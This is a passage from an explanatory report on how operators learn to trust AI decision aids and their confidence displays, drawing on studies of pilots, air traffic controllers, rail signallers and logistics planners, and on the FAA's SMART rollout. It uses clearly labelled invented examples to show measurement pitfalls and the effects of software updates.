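| Judgement recorded before the advice appears | Whether operator and aid reach the same answer separately | It takes time, and long use may already have changed the operator's judgement |
| Judgement recorded after the advice | Whether the operator goes along with the aid | It includes the influence of the advice |
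| Shadow running | Whether the aid matches decisions in real work | It doesn't show how operators would react to the advice |

People shift their judgement towards the advice they are given. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who at first disagreed with an AI sometimes changed their answer, even when they had been right. Suppose the captain in the 200 cases adopts the aid's answer in six of the 20 where they disagree, three in each direction. Agreement rises from 90% to 93% and kappa from 0.44 to 0.61, so the aid looks considerably better although it has not changed.

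Recording the captain's answer first removes this effect. It also captures how sure the captain was, which the airline needs in order to compare the captain's confidence with the display's. However, a crew dealing with an engine failure has no time to fill in a form, so this procedure is mainly suited to simulators and quiet phases of flight. Captains who have already recorded an answer may also be more reluctant to change it, which would make the aid seem less persuasive than it is in normal use.

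Shadow running means operating the aid alongside real work while hiding its advice from the crew. An airline could do this on every flight for a year and compare the aid's recommendations with what crews did. The cases are real, and the advice can't influence anyone. But when the aid recommended a different airport from the one the crew chose, only the crew's choice has an outcome. A panel of captains could review these cases, preferably without knowing which airport the aid had recommended, since the Swedish controllers rated similar solutions differently depending on their supposed source.

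Crews' decisions also depend on information the aid may not have, such as a request from the airline's operations centre. A mismatch in shadow running may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor judgement on either side.

### Separating influence from improvement

Agreement may rise over several months for at least four reasons. The operators may have moved towards the aid, the manufacturer may have retrained the aid on the operators' decisions, the cases may have become easier, or the operators may be accepting more advice because they are busier. Retraining makes the rise especially hard to interpret if the aid influenced the decisions it learns from, because the operators and the aid are then each influencing the other's answers.

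Recording judgements before the advice appears doesn't fully solve this, because a captain who has used an aid for a year may have learned to favour the kinds of options it recommends. To detect this, an airline can keep a fixed set of old cases and the original version of the aid's recommendations for them. Captains judge these cases without the aid when it is introduced and again a year later, with place names and other details changed to prevent recognition, as in MUFASA. Captains who have never used the aid do the same. If agreement with the old recommendations rises more among users than among non-users, using the aid has probably changed their judgement.

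Such a change isn't necessarily bad, because the captains may have learned something. The set therefore needs cases with known answers, including some that the aid got wrong. The invented results below cover 100 two-way decisions, of which the aid got 80 right.

| Captains judging without the aid | Agree with its 80 right answers | Agree with its 20 wrong answers | Overall agreement | Captains' accuracy |
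|---|---|---|---|---|
| At introduction | 70 | 6 | 76% | 84% |
| A year later, if they learned from it | 76 | 6 | 82% | 90% |
| A year later, if they absorbed its errors | 70 | 12 | 82% | 78% |

Overall agreement rises by the same six points whether the captains have become better or worse. Without the cases the aid got wrong, the airline couldn't tell these outcomes apart.

The airline can measure the immediate influence of advice by withholding it at random in simulator sessions. If captains choose the airport the aid recommends in 80% of cases when they see the advice and 72% when they don't, seeing it accounts for about eight percentage points. Random selection matters because withholding advice only when the aid's confidence is low would compare captains' unaided choices in the hardest cases with their aided choices in easier ones.

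### Trust questionnaires

A captain may agree with an aid without having consulted it, or follow it reluctantly, so agreement doesn't measure trust. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, often with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from one to seven, for example that it is reliable or that they are suspicious of it.

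In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, Hunt (2013) gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to retired controllers after each 55-minute run of a NASA simulation of arrivals at Atlanta. A tool predicted how early or late each aircraft would be and advised a speed to correct this. The researchers varied the errors in the wind forecasts and in the predicted aircraft performance.

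To measure reliance, Hunt tested whether the gap between the controllers' instructions and the advised speed depended on the delay that the tool displayed. The relationship was significant in two of the six error conditions, which she interprets as controllers following the tool's output more closely. Ratings of positive statements about the tool stood out in only one of those two conditions. She concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

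That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the colour-identification experiment by Holland and colleagues, in which dependence followed reliability but trust did not. But the NASA data add little support. The reliance analysis covers only three controllers. The analysis of positive ratings appears to treat each controller's answers to five statements as if they came from five people. Neither measure was notably different in the condition with large errors of both kinds, where a change would seem most likely. A controller whose departures from the advice depend on the displayed delay may be correcting the tool rather than relying on it.

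A fourth controller stopped using the speed advice after the second run, complaining that it was "jumping all over the place". Hunt had to leave this controller out of the analysis. Any log of how operators use advice likewise underrepresents the people who trust the advice least, because they leave the fewest records.

The wording of a questionnaire also matters. Hunt cites a 2003 experiment by Masalonis and Parasuraman in which trained participants' trust rose and fell with the reliability of a conflict-detection aid. They had rated its accuracy in particular situations, whereas the Jian scale measures trust in the system in general. An operator can sensibly rate today's wind forecasts low and the tool that uses them high. For a confidence display, "How often is advice marked 95% right?" is a better question than "Do you trust the system?" because the answer can be compared with a count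 of how often the advice was right.

Asking operators whether their trust is well calibrated works less well. In Rehman's survey of AI users, this self-assessment correlated at 0.63 with trust. People who trust a system may simply feel confident that their trust is justified. Rehman couldn't check this, because each person rated a system of their own choosing and nobody measured how well those systems performed.

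### Inferring trust from choices

Researchers can also infer trust from what people choose. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had online participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The method assumes that people who choose the automatic inspection believe it is more likely to be right than they are. If they are in fact the more accurate, the choice counts as overtrust:

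choice = automatic, although P_man > P_auto,

where P_man is the person's true success rate and P_auto the drone's. The reverse counts as undertrust. The program issued a warning when it found overtrust at the current checkpoint and at least one of the two before it.

The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm, while people who inspected the images themselves were right more than 80% of the time in both conditions. Although an indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, participants who received no warnings hardly changed their behaviour, inspecting 15% of images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm. Participants who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected 17% in good weather and 63% in the storm. Their sensitivity was higher than that of participants without warnings, but accuracy did not differ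 significantly between the groups. The results cover 116 people and exclude another 78 who failed to inspect enough checkpoints in time.

This method doesn't interrupt people with questions, and it responds within a few decisions. However, people's choices can depend on things other than trust. Automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and manual inspection about 15, and participants had a time limit, so some may have preferred the drone because it was quicker. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a factor for how willing the person is to do the job by hand, but somebody has to estimate that factor for each task. A captain might likewise follow an aid to save time, or because overruling it would be hard to defend in court.

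The method also needs good estimates of both success rates. An experimenter can set the drone's accuracy at 50%, but an airline rarely knows how often its captains or its aid choose the best airport.

Even with those estimates, a choice shows only whether the operator trusts the aid's recommendation more or less than their own answer. Suppose a captain is 88% sure of one airport. If the captain switches to another that the aid marks 95%, they presumably think the aid's recommendation has a better than 88% chance of being right. If they refuse to switch to one marked 80%, they read that 80% as less than 88%. Enough of these choices would show how the captain interprets each part of the scale. But only disagreements between the captain and the aid provide this information, and the invented log had 20 of them in 200 cases.

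## How trust changes over months and years of use

Experts who work with a system for years learn things about it that they couldn't learn in a short test session. Researchers have studied air traffic controllers, rail signallers and logistics planners with this kind of experience. None of these studies reports that the system showed a confidence score, so they can show what experts learn without one, but not how trust in a score develops.

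### Learning where a conflict alert fails

Air traffic controllers have had short-term conflict alerts, which warn them that two aircraft may soon come too close, for several decades. Rob Procter of the University of Warwick interviewed UK controllers about their tools for Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to do similar work. In a 2026 article that Stuff republished, Procter quotes one who remembered that "we were all quite nervous" when the alert came out, because nobody knew how it would work. The nervousness soon faded as controllers found that its predictions were right "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and learned the few situations in which they were wrong.

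The controller is vague about the alert's overall reliability but confident about knowing where it fails. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report similar accounts from a study in which they observed two UK operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers. One said a tool was "spot on" about 90% of the time, but took extra care in situations where its output had misled them before. Another said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between dependable and undependable behaviour a tool's "trust contours". They mention no confidence score, so these controllers apparently worked out the contours for themselves.

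An operator who knows where an aid tends to fail can separate ordinary cases from those that need care, much as a confidence display with two bands would. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time, so that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 15 of those 20 errors fall among 50 recommendations of one recognisable kind. The operator can find three quarters of the errors by checking those 50, whereas someone who knows only the overall accuracy has no reason to check one recommendation more closely than another.

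Operators can also learn a weak spot much more easily than an overall accuracy rate. Recommendations of the troublesome kind are right only 70% of the time, so nine of them have an 80% chance of including at least two errors. If they were right 98% of the time, the chance would be about 1%. Operators would need more than 1,700 cases to tell an overall rate of 98% from one of 97%.

Operators may see weak spots that don't exist. If a tool is right 98% of the time in each of 20 kinds of situation, an operator who sees nine cases of each has a 23% chance of seeing two or more errors in the same kind of situation. Knowing how the tool works protects against this, because it gives the operator a reason to expect trouble in some situations and not in others. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, list this knowledge among the things controllers draw on when they decide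 whether to believe a tool.

The controllers' contours may not be accurate. A controller who turns an aircraft after an alert never finds out whether the two aircraft would have come too close, so the clearest feedback comes from alerts the controller watched but didn't act on. Procter and Rouncefield recorded what controllers did and said but didn't count how many of the dismissed alerts were actually spurious. The story of early nerves and later confidence also rests on one person's memory of events long past.

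### Colleagues, training and institutions

Controllers also learn about the tools by swapping tips within their "watch", a group of about 15 who regularly share the same shifts. Suppose each controller meets a particular awkward situation once every five years on average. In any one year, a controller has an 18% chance of meeting it, but there is a 95% chance that somebody in a watch of 15 will. If people talk about what they have seen, everyone in the watch can learn from it.

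A watch can pass on a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that watches have always interpreted information and used equipment differently. Some of these differences may suit different airspace or be harmless matters of style. But if two watches handle the same traffic and one routinely dismisses a warning that the other acts on, at least one could probably improve.

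Trust between colleagues develops much as trust in tools does. With a familiar and experienced colleague, a controller may leave some agreements unspoken and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster. With a stranger or someone newly qualified, the controller is more explicit and cautious. According to Procter and Rouncefield, trust in the institution is the baseline in such cases, because controllers know that a new colleague has passed the same training and validation as everyone else.

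A new confidence display could start from a similar baseline. Certification and the manufacturer's test results would give operators a reason to take the score seriously at first, and experience would then refine how much they trust it in particular situations. This only works if operators trust the approval process. If controllers think that managers approved a tool to meet a deadline, certification will give them little reason to trust its scores.

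### Rail signallers with at least five years' experience

A study of UK rail signallers suggests that operators can still view a system differently after years of using it. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed 21 signallers who had used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which late trains get priority. It doesn't show which route it will set next or how confident it is, so signallers have to predict its next route from experience. They can step in by setting a route before ARS does or by switching it off for part of the track.

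The researchers recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave out a questionnaire. The signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening. Those on the same workstation had nearly identical traffic, so differences in how much they intervened came largely from the signallers themselves. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although the trains ran smoothly on both.

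The signallers knew the main strength and weakness of ARS. All agreed that it performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral, and most thought ARS less competent than themselves, but all except one chose to use it. Neutral was arguably the right rating for the whole system, because ARS is good at one part of the job and poor at another.

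Signallers who intervened less reported understanding ARS better, finding it more predictable and trusting it more than those who intervened more. The two groups differed on only one of the six questions about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues suggest that in real safety-critical systems, understanding and feedback may matter more to trust than reliability does, and that trust in these systems may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory.

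This conclusion goes too far. Laboratory researchers give some participants a reliable aid and others an unreliable one, so differences in reliability can lead to differences in trust. The signallers all used the same system, so its reliability could hardly explain why their trust differed, even if it was the main reason any of them trusted it.

The evidence on understanding is also weak. Nobody tested how well the signallers understood ARS, and the comparison involved eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity would produce about three significant differences by chance, and the researchers found nine. One of these is odd because signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about what it intends to do, although it doesn't show the route it will set. They may have been thinking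 of their ability to query it by keyboard, but people who like a system may also rate everything about it more highly.

*Understanding Is Key* also summarises a study of test pilots' trust in a prototype of the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground if it predicts a crash and the pilot hasn't reacted. Pilots have no time to read a confidence score at that point, so they have to decide beforehand whether to trust the system. The test pilots' trust depended on false alarms, performance, transparency and their familiarity with the manoeuvre. The study didn't examine how trust affected their use of the system, and a study of a prototype can't show what happens after years of service.

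### Logistics experts who overrode correct plans

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts could clearly point out its faults but had still come to trust it. The UK controllers show how this is possible, since a fault an expert can predict does much less harm than an unexpected one.

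The experts found it harder to trust the system because it behaved inconsistently and its developers kept trying to improve it. Both made it harder for the experts to understand the system and feel in control of it. An expert who has spent a year learning where a planner fails may have to start again when the developers change it.

The experts also overrode plans they knew were correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, the cheapest plan might give the same driver every late finish. A higher confidence score wouldn't have changed the experts' decisions, because they already agreed that the plans were correct by the planner's criteria. A company that counted these overrides as distrust or underreliance would be misinterpreting them. It would do better to ask for the reason for each override, and perhaps to add drivers' working hours to the planner's criteria.

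The study's abstract mentions no confidence score, so the findings are about trust in the planner as a whole. The experts had also stayed in the job, so the interviews left out anyone who found the planner unbearable and quit in the first year. This may make long use look better for trust than it is.

### What makes this knowledge out of date

A software update can remove old weak spots and create new ones. Suppose an update to the aid that is right 98% of the time halves its errors but spreads them across more of its recommendations. An operator who still checks only the 50 recommendations that used to cause trouble will catch every error among them but miss the errors elsewhere.

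| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 50 familiar trouble cases | 15 | 1 |
| Errors elsewhere | 5 | 9 |
| All errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the operator doesn't catch | 5 | 9 |

Suppose an update halves an aid's errors, but nearly twice as many get past the operator. An update that fixed the old weak spots without adding new ones would have done no harm. Developers and users can therefore disagree about whether a new version is better, and both have a point. A confidence display could help after such an update if it gave low scores to the new weak spots, provided that engineers had retested the score, since an update can make it drift.

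Even when the software stays the same, operators can't know how a tool will behave in a situation none of them has met. Signallers know that ARS copes badly with disruption because disruption is common on railways. A long run of good results in ordinary conditions may make people overconfident about how a tool will handle rare ones. The input check that EASA asks for helps because it detects cases outside the conditions a system was designed for without relying on anyone's memory.

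Staff turnover slowly removes first-hand knowledge of a tool. If a tenth of controllers leave each year, only about a third of those who saw the tool introduced are still there ten years later. Their successors learn the exceptions as advice from colleagues, often without having seen the failures behind them. They may follow the advice long after an update has made it wrong, or drop it because they never understood the reason for it. Procter and Rouncefield consider this informal sharing as important as formal training, but few organisations write the advice down.

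The fourth threat is that operators may lose their own skill. To notice that advice is wrong, an operator usually needs some idea of the right answer. Captain A in the earlier example reached 85% accuracy by deciding alone whenever the aid's confidence was low. If years of following advice reduced the captain's unaided accuracy from 80% to 60%, the same as the aid's accuracy when its confidence is low, this policy would produce 75% accuracy. That is no better than always following the aid, even if the aid's confidence score remained as well calibrated as before.

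Procter and Rouncefield cite several warnings that controllers could lose skills if they only supervise an AI agent that controls the traffic. The risk is probably smaller if the controller stays in charge and the agent makes recommendations. UK controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. That rule protects their skills only if they do the controlling themselves, so regulators will have to decide whether time spent watching an agent counts. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on work.

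### What a single session can't show

Most studies of AI advice are too short to show how trust changes over months or years. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mainly used single sessions to test ways to reduce overreliance, including telling people how uncertain the AI is. They measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately afterwards, so their results don't show whether the effects last.

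The best evidence for confidence displays comes from the icing experiment, but its instructor pilots flew only 28 approaches each, so it doesn't show how the benefit would change over months of use. The benefit might have grown as the pilots learned when low-confidence advice was worth following, or faded as the graph became a familiar part of the cockpit. De Jong cites research in which people learned to dismiss repeated computer warnings automatically, and expects the same to happen with prompts to reflect on AI advice. People could well learn to ignore a confidence score that reads "90%" on most days, although de Jong doesn't discuss that case.

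Most longer studies track trust or reliance rather than skill. De Jong argues that an operator's reliance on an aid can stay appropriate while the ability to decide without it declines, and that measures of trust and reliance may not reveal the decline. One study of skill followed chess players who used AI feedback over time, and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. An airline crew on a tight schedule has less choice than a chess player about how to practise.

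De Jong also doubts that habits which slow people down will survive at work. It is sensible for a captain to write down a choice of airport before looking at the aid's recommendation, but this adds time to every decision. Participants in an experiment do it because the researcher told them to, while people in a busy operation will tend to skip it and find a rival product that doesn't require it more convenient. De Jong offers questions rather than new data, and some of the worries may be exaggerated. Still, it is hard to dispute that an hour-long experiment can't show how people will use an aid over the following year.

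An airline could measure these effects by introducing a confidence display to some crews, chosen at random, a year before others and testing both groups in the simulator several times during that year. Some sessions would have to take place without the display. If the crews who had the display did better than the others when using it but worse without it, the airline would know how much their unaided performance had suffered.

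### Experience that an organisation can supply

Individual staff see too few cases to test a confidence score, but an airline or air traffic control provider can collect far more outcomes and sort them by situation. The invented report below covers a year of recommendations marked 90%, from every crew that used the aid.

| Situation | Known outcomes | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
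| Routine weather | 600 | 558 | 93% | 91–95% |
| Thunderstorms nearby | 150 | 117 | 78% | 71–84% |
| Airport new to the airline | 50 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| All | 800 | 720 | 90% | 88–92% |

A calibration report with only the last row would show no problem. The second row shows that advice marked 90% deserves less trust when there are storms around, which a veteran might have learned over a career and a newcomer can read in ten seconds. The third row has only 50 cases, which is too few to conclude much.

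Pooled records can also test what operators believe. If a watch thinks a tool is unreliable with slow-climbing aircraft, but the records show it was right in 295 of 300 such cases, the watch can stop worrying. If the records confirm the belief, it should go into the training course so that it isn't lost when the people who discovered it retire. For this to work, operators need an easy way to report where a tool failed, and they have to feel safe using it.

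A useful report would also state how many outcomes are unknown, since missing outcomes for rejected advice can make an aid look better than it is. The airline should report results separately for each version of the software. Suppose it collects 100 outcomes a month in a confidence band. By the earlier calculation, it needs just over three months to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%. If the manufacturer updates the aid every two months, the airline will never have enough data to do this for the version in use.

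The manufacturer can help operators judge a new version sooner by running it on stored cases with known outcomes before release. It can then tell them which kinds of case now get different advice or a different confidence score, and how often the change was an improvement. A captain could act on a note such as "advice in strong crosswinds has changed; scores above 90% are now right 88% of the time in storms, up from 78%", but not on "Version 4.2 improves performance".

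Procter and Rouncefield recommend something similar for AI agents in air traffic control, with training on the agents' strengths and limitations and procedures for continuous monitoring and organisational learning. Operators would still need personal experience, because a table can't list every situation and they may not believe it until they have seen some of the failures themselves. But the table would let them start with what the whole organisation knows.

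### The FAA's SMART software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced AI software called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the software as being introduced in "a limited mode". On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's extension to all 22 centres that control en route traffic.

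SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

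The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short public summary, lists forecasts and planning recommendations that the software updates throughout the day. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story, adds that the software produces data visualisations, but neither source mentions a confidence score.

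If the process works as the FAA describes it, local managers see only recommendations that two other groups have already forwarded. They will learn from experience how far to trust the software and those groups combined, which may be more reliable than the software alone. If the FAA later removed either group from the process, that experience would be a poor guide to the recommendations managers then received.

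In early results, the FAA reported that SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights by 10 November, and that these flights took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel on average. That is between three and four flights a day, in a region with three large airports. The figures cover only recommendations that people accepted. They don't show how many recommendations SMART made, how many of them people rejected, or how many turned out badly, so a manager can't use them to judge how often to trust SMART. The savings also depend on an estimate of how each flight would have gone on its original route.

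In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked how the FAA records whether staff accept or override a recommendation, how much weight staff should give it, what training staff had received, and which measures would decide whether a 90-day evaluation had succeeded (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They understood that the evaluation would come before national deployment. The FAA announced the expansion on day 50 of the evaluation, and its announcement didn't address their questions about testing and training.

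A group of 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They said they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it, and asked for a reply by 30 November (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA told Reuters that it would respond to the lawmakers directly. The letter also mentioned a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause and says the software doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

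The FAA may hold records that it hasn't published, so the lawmakers' questions are not evidence that it failed to test the software. Two of their other concerns could affect whether staff learn to trust SMART for good reasons. They cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. If that is true, or if staff believe it is, people will be slower to report where the software fails. And *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union told NPR it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. UK controllers came to trust their conflict alert by sharing what they learned about its failures. For staff across 22 centres to do the same, the FAA would have to tell them which recommendations their colleagues rejected and how the accepted ones turned out.
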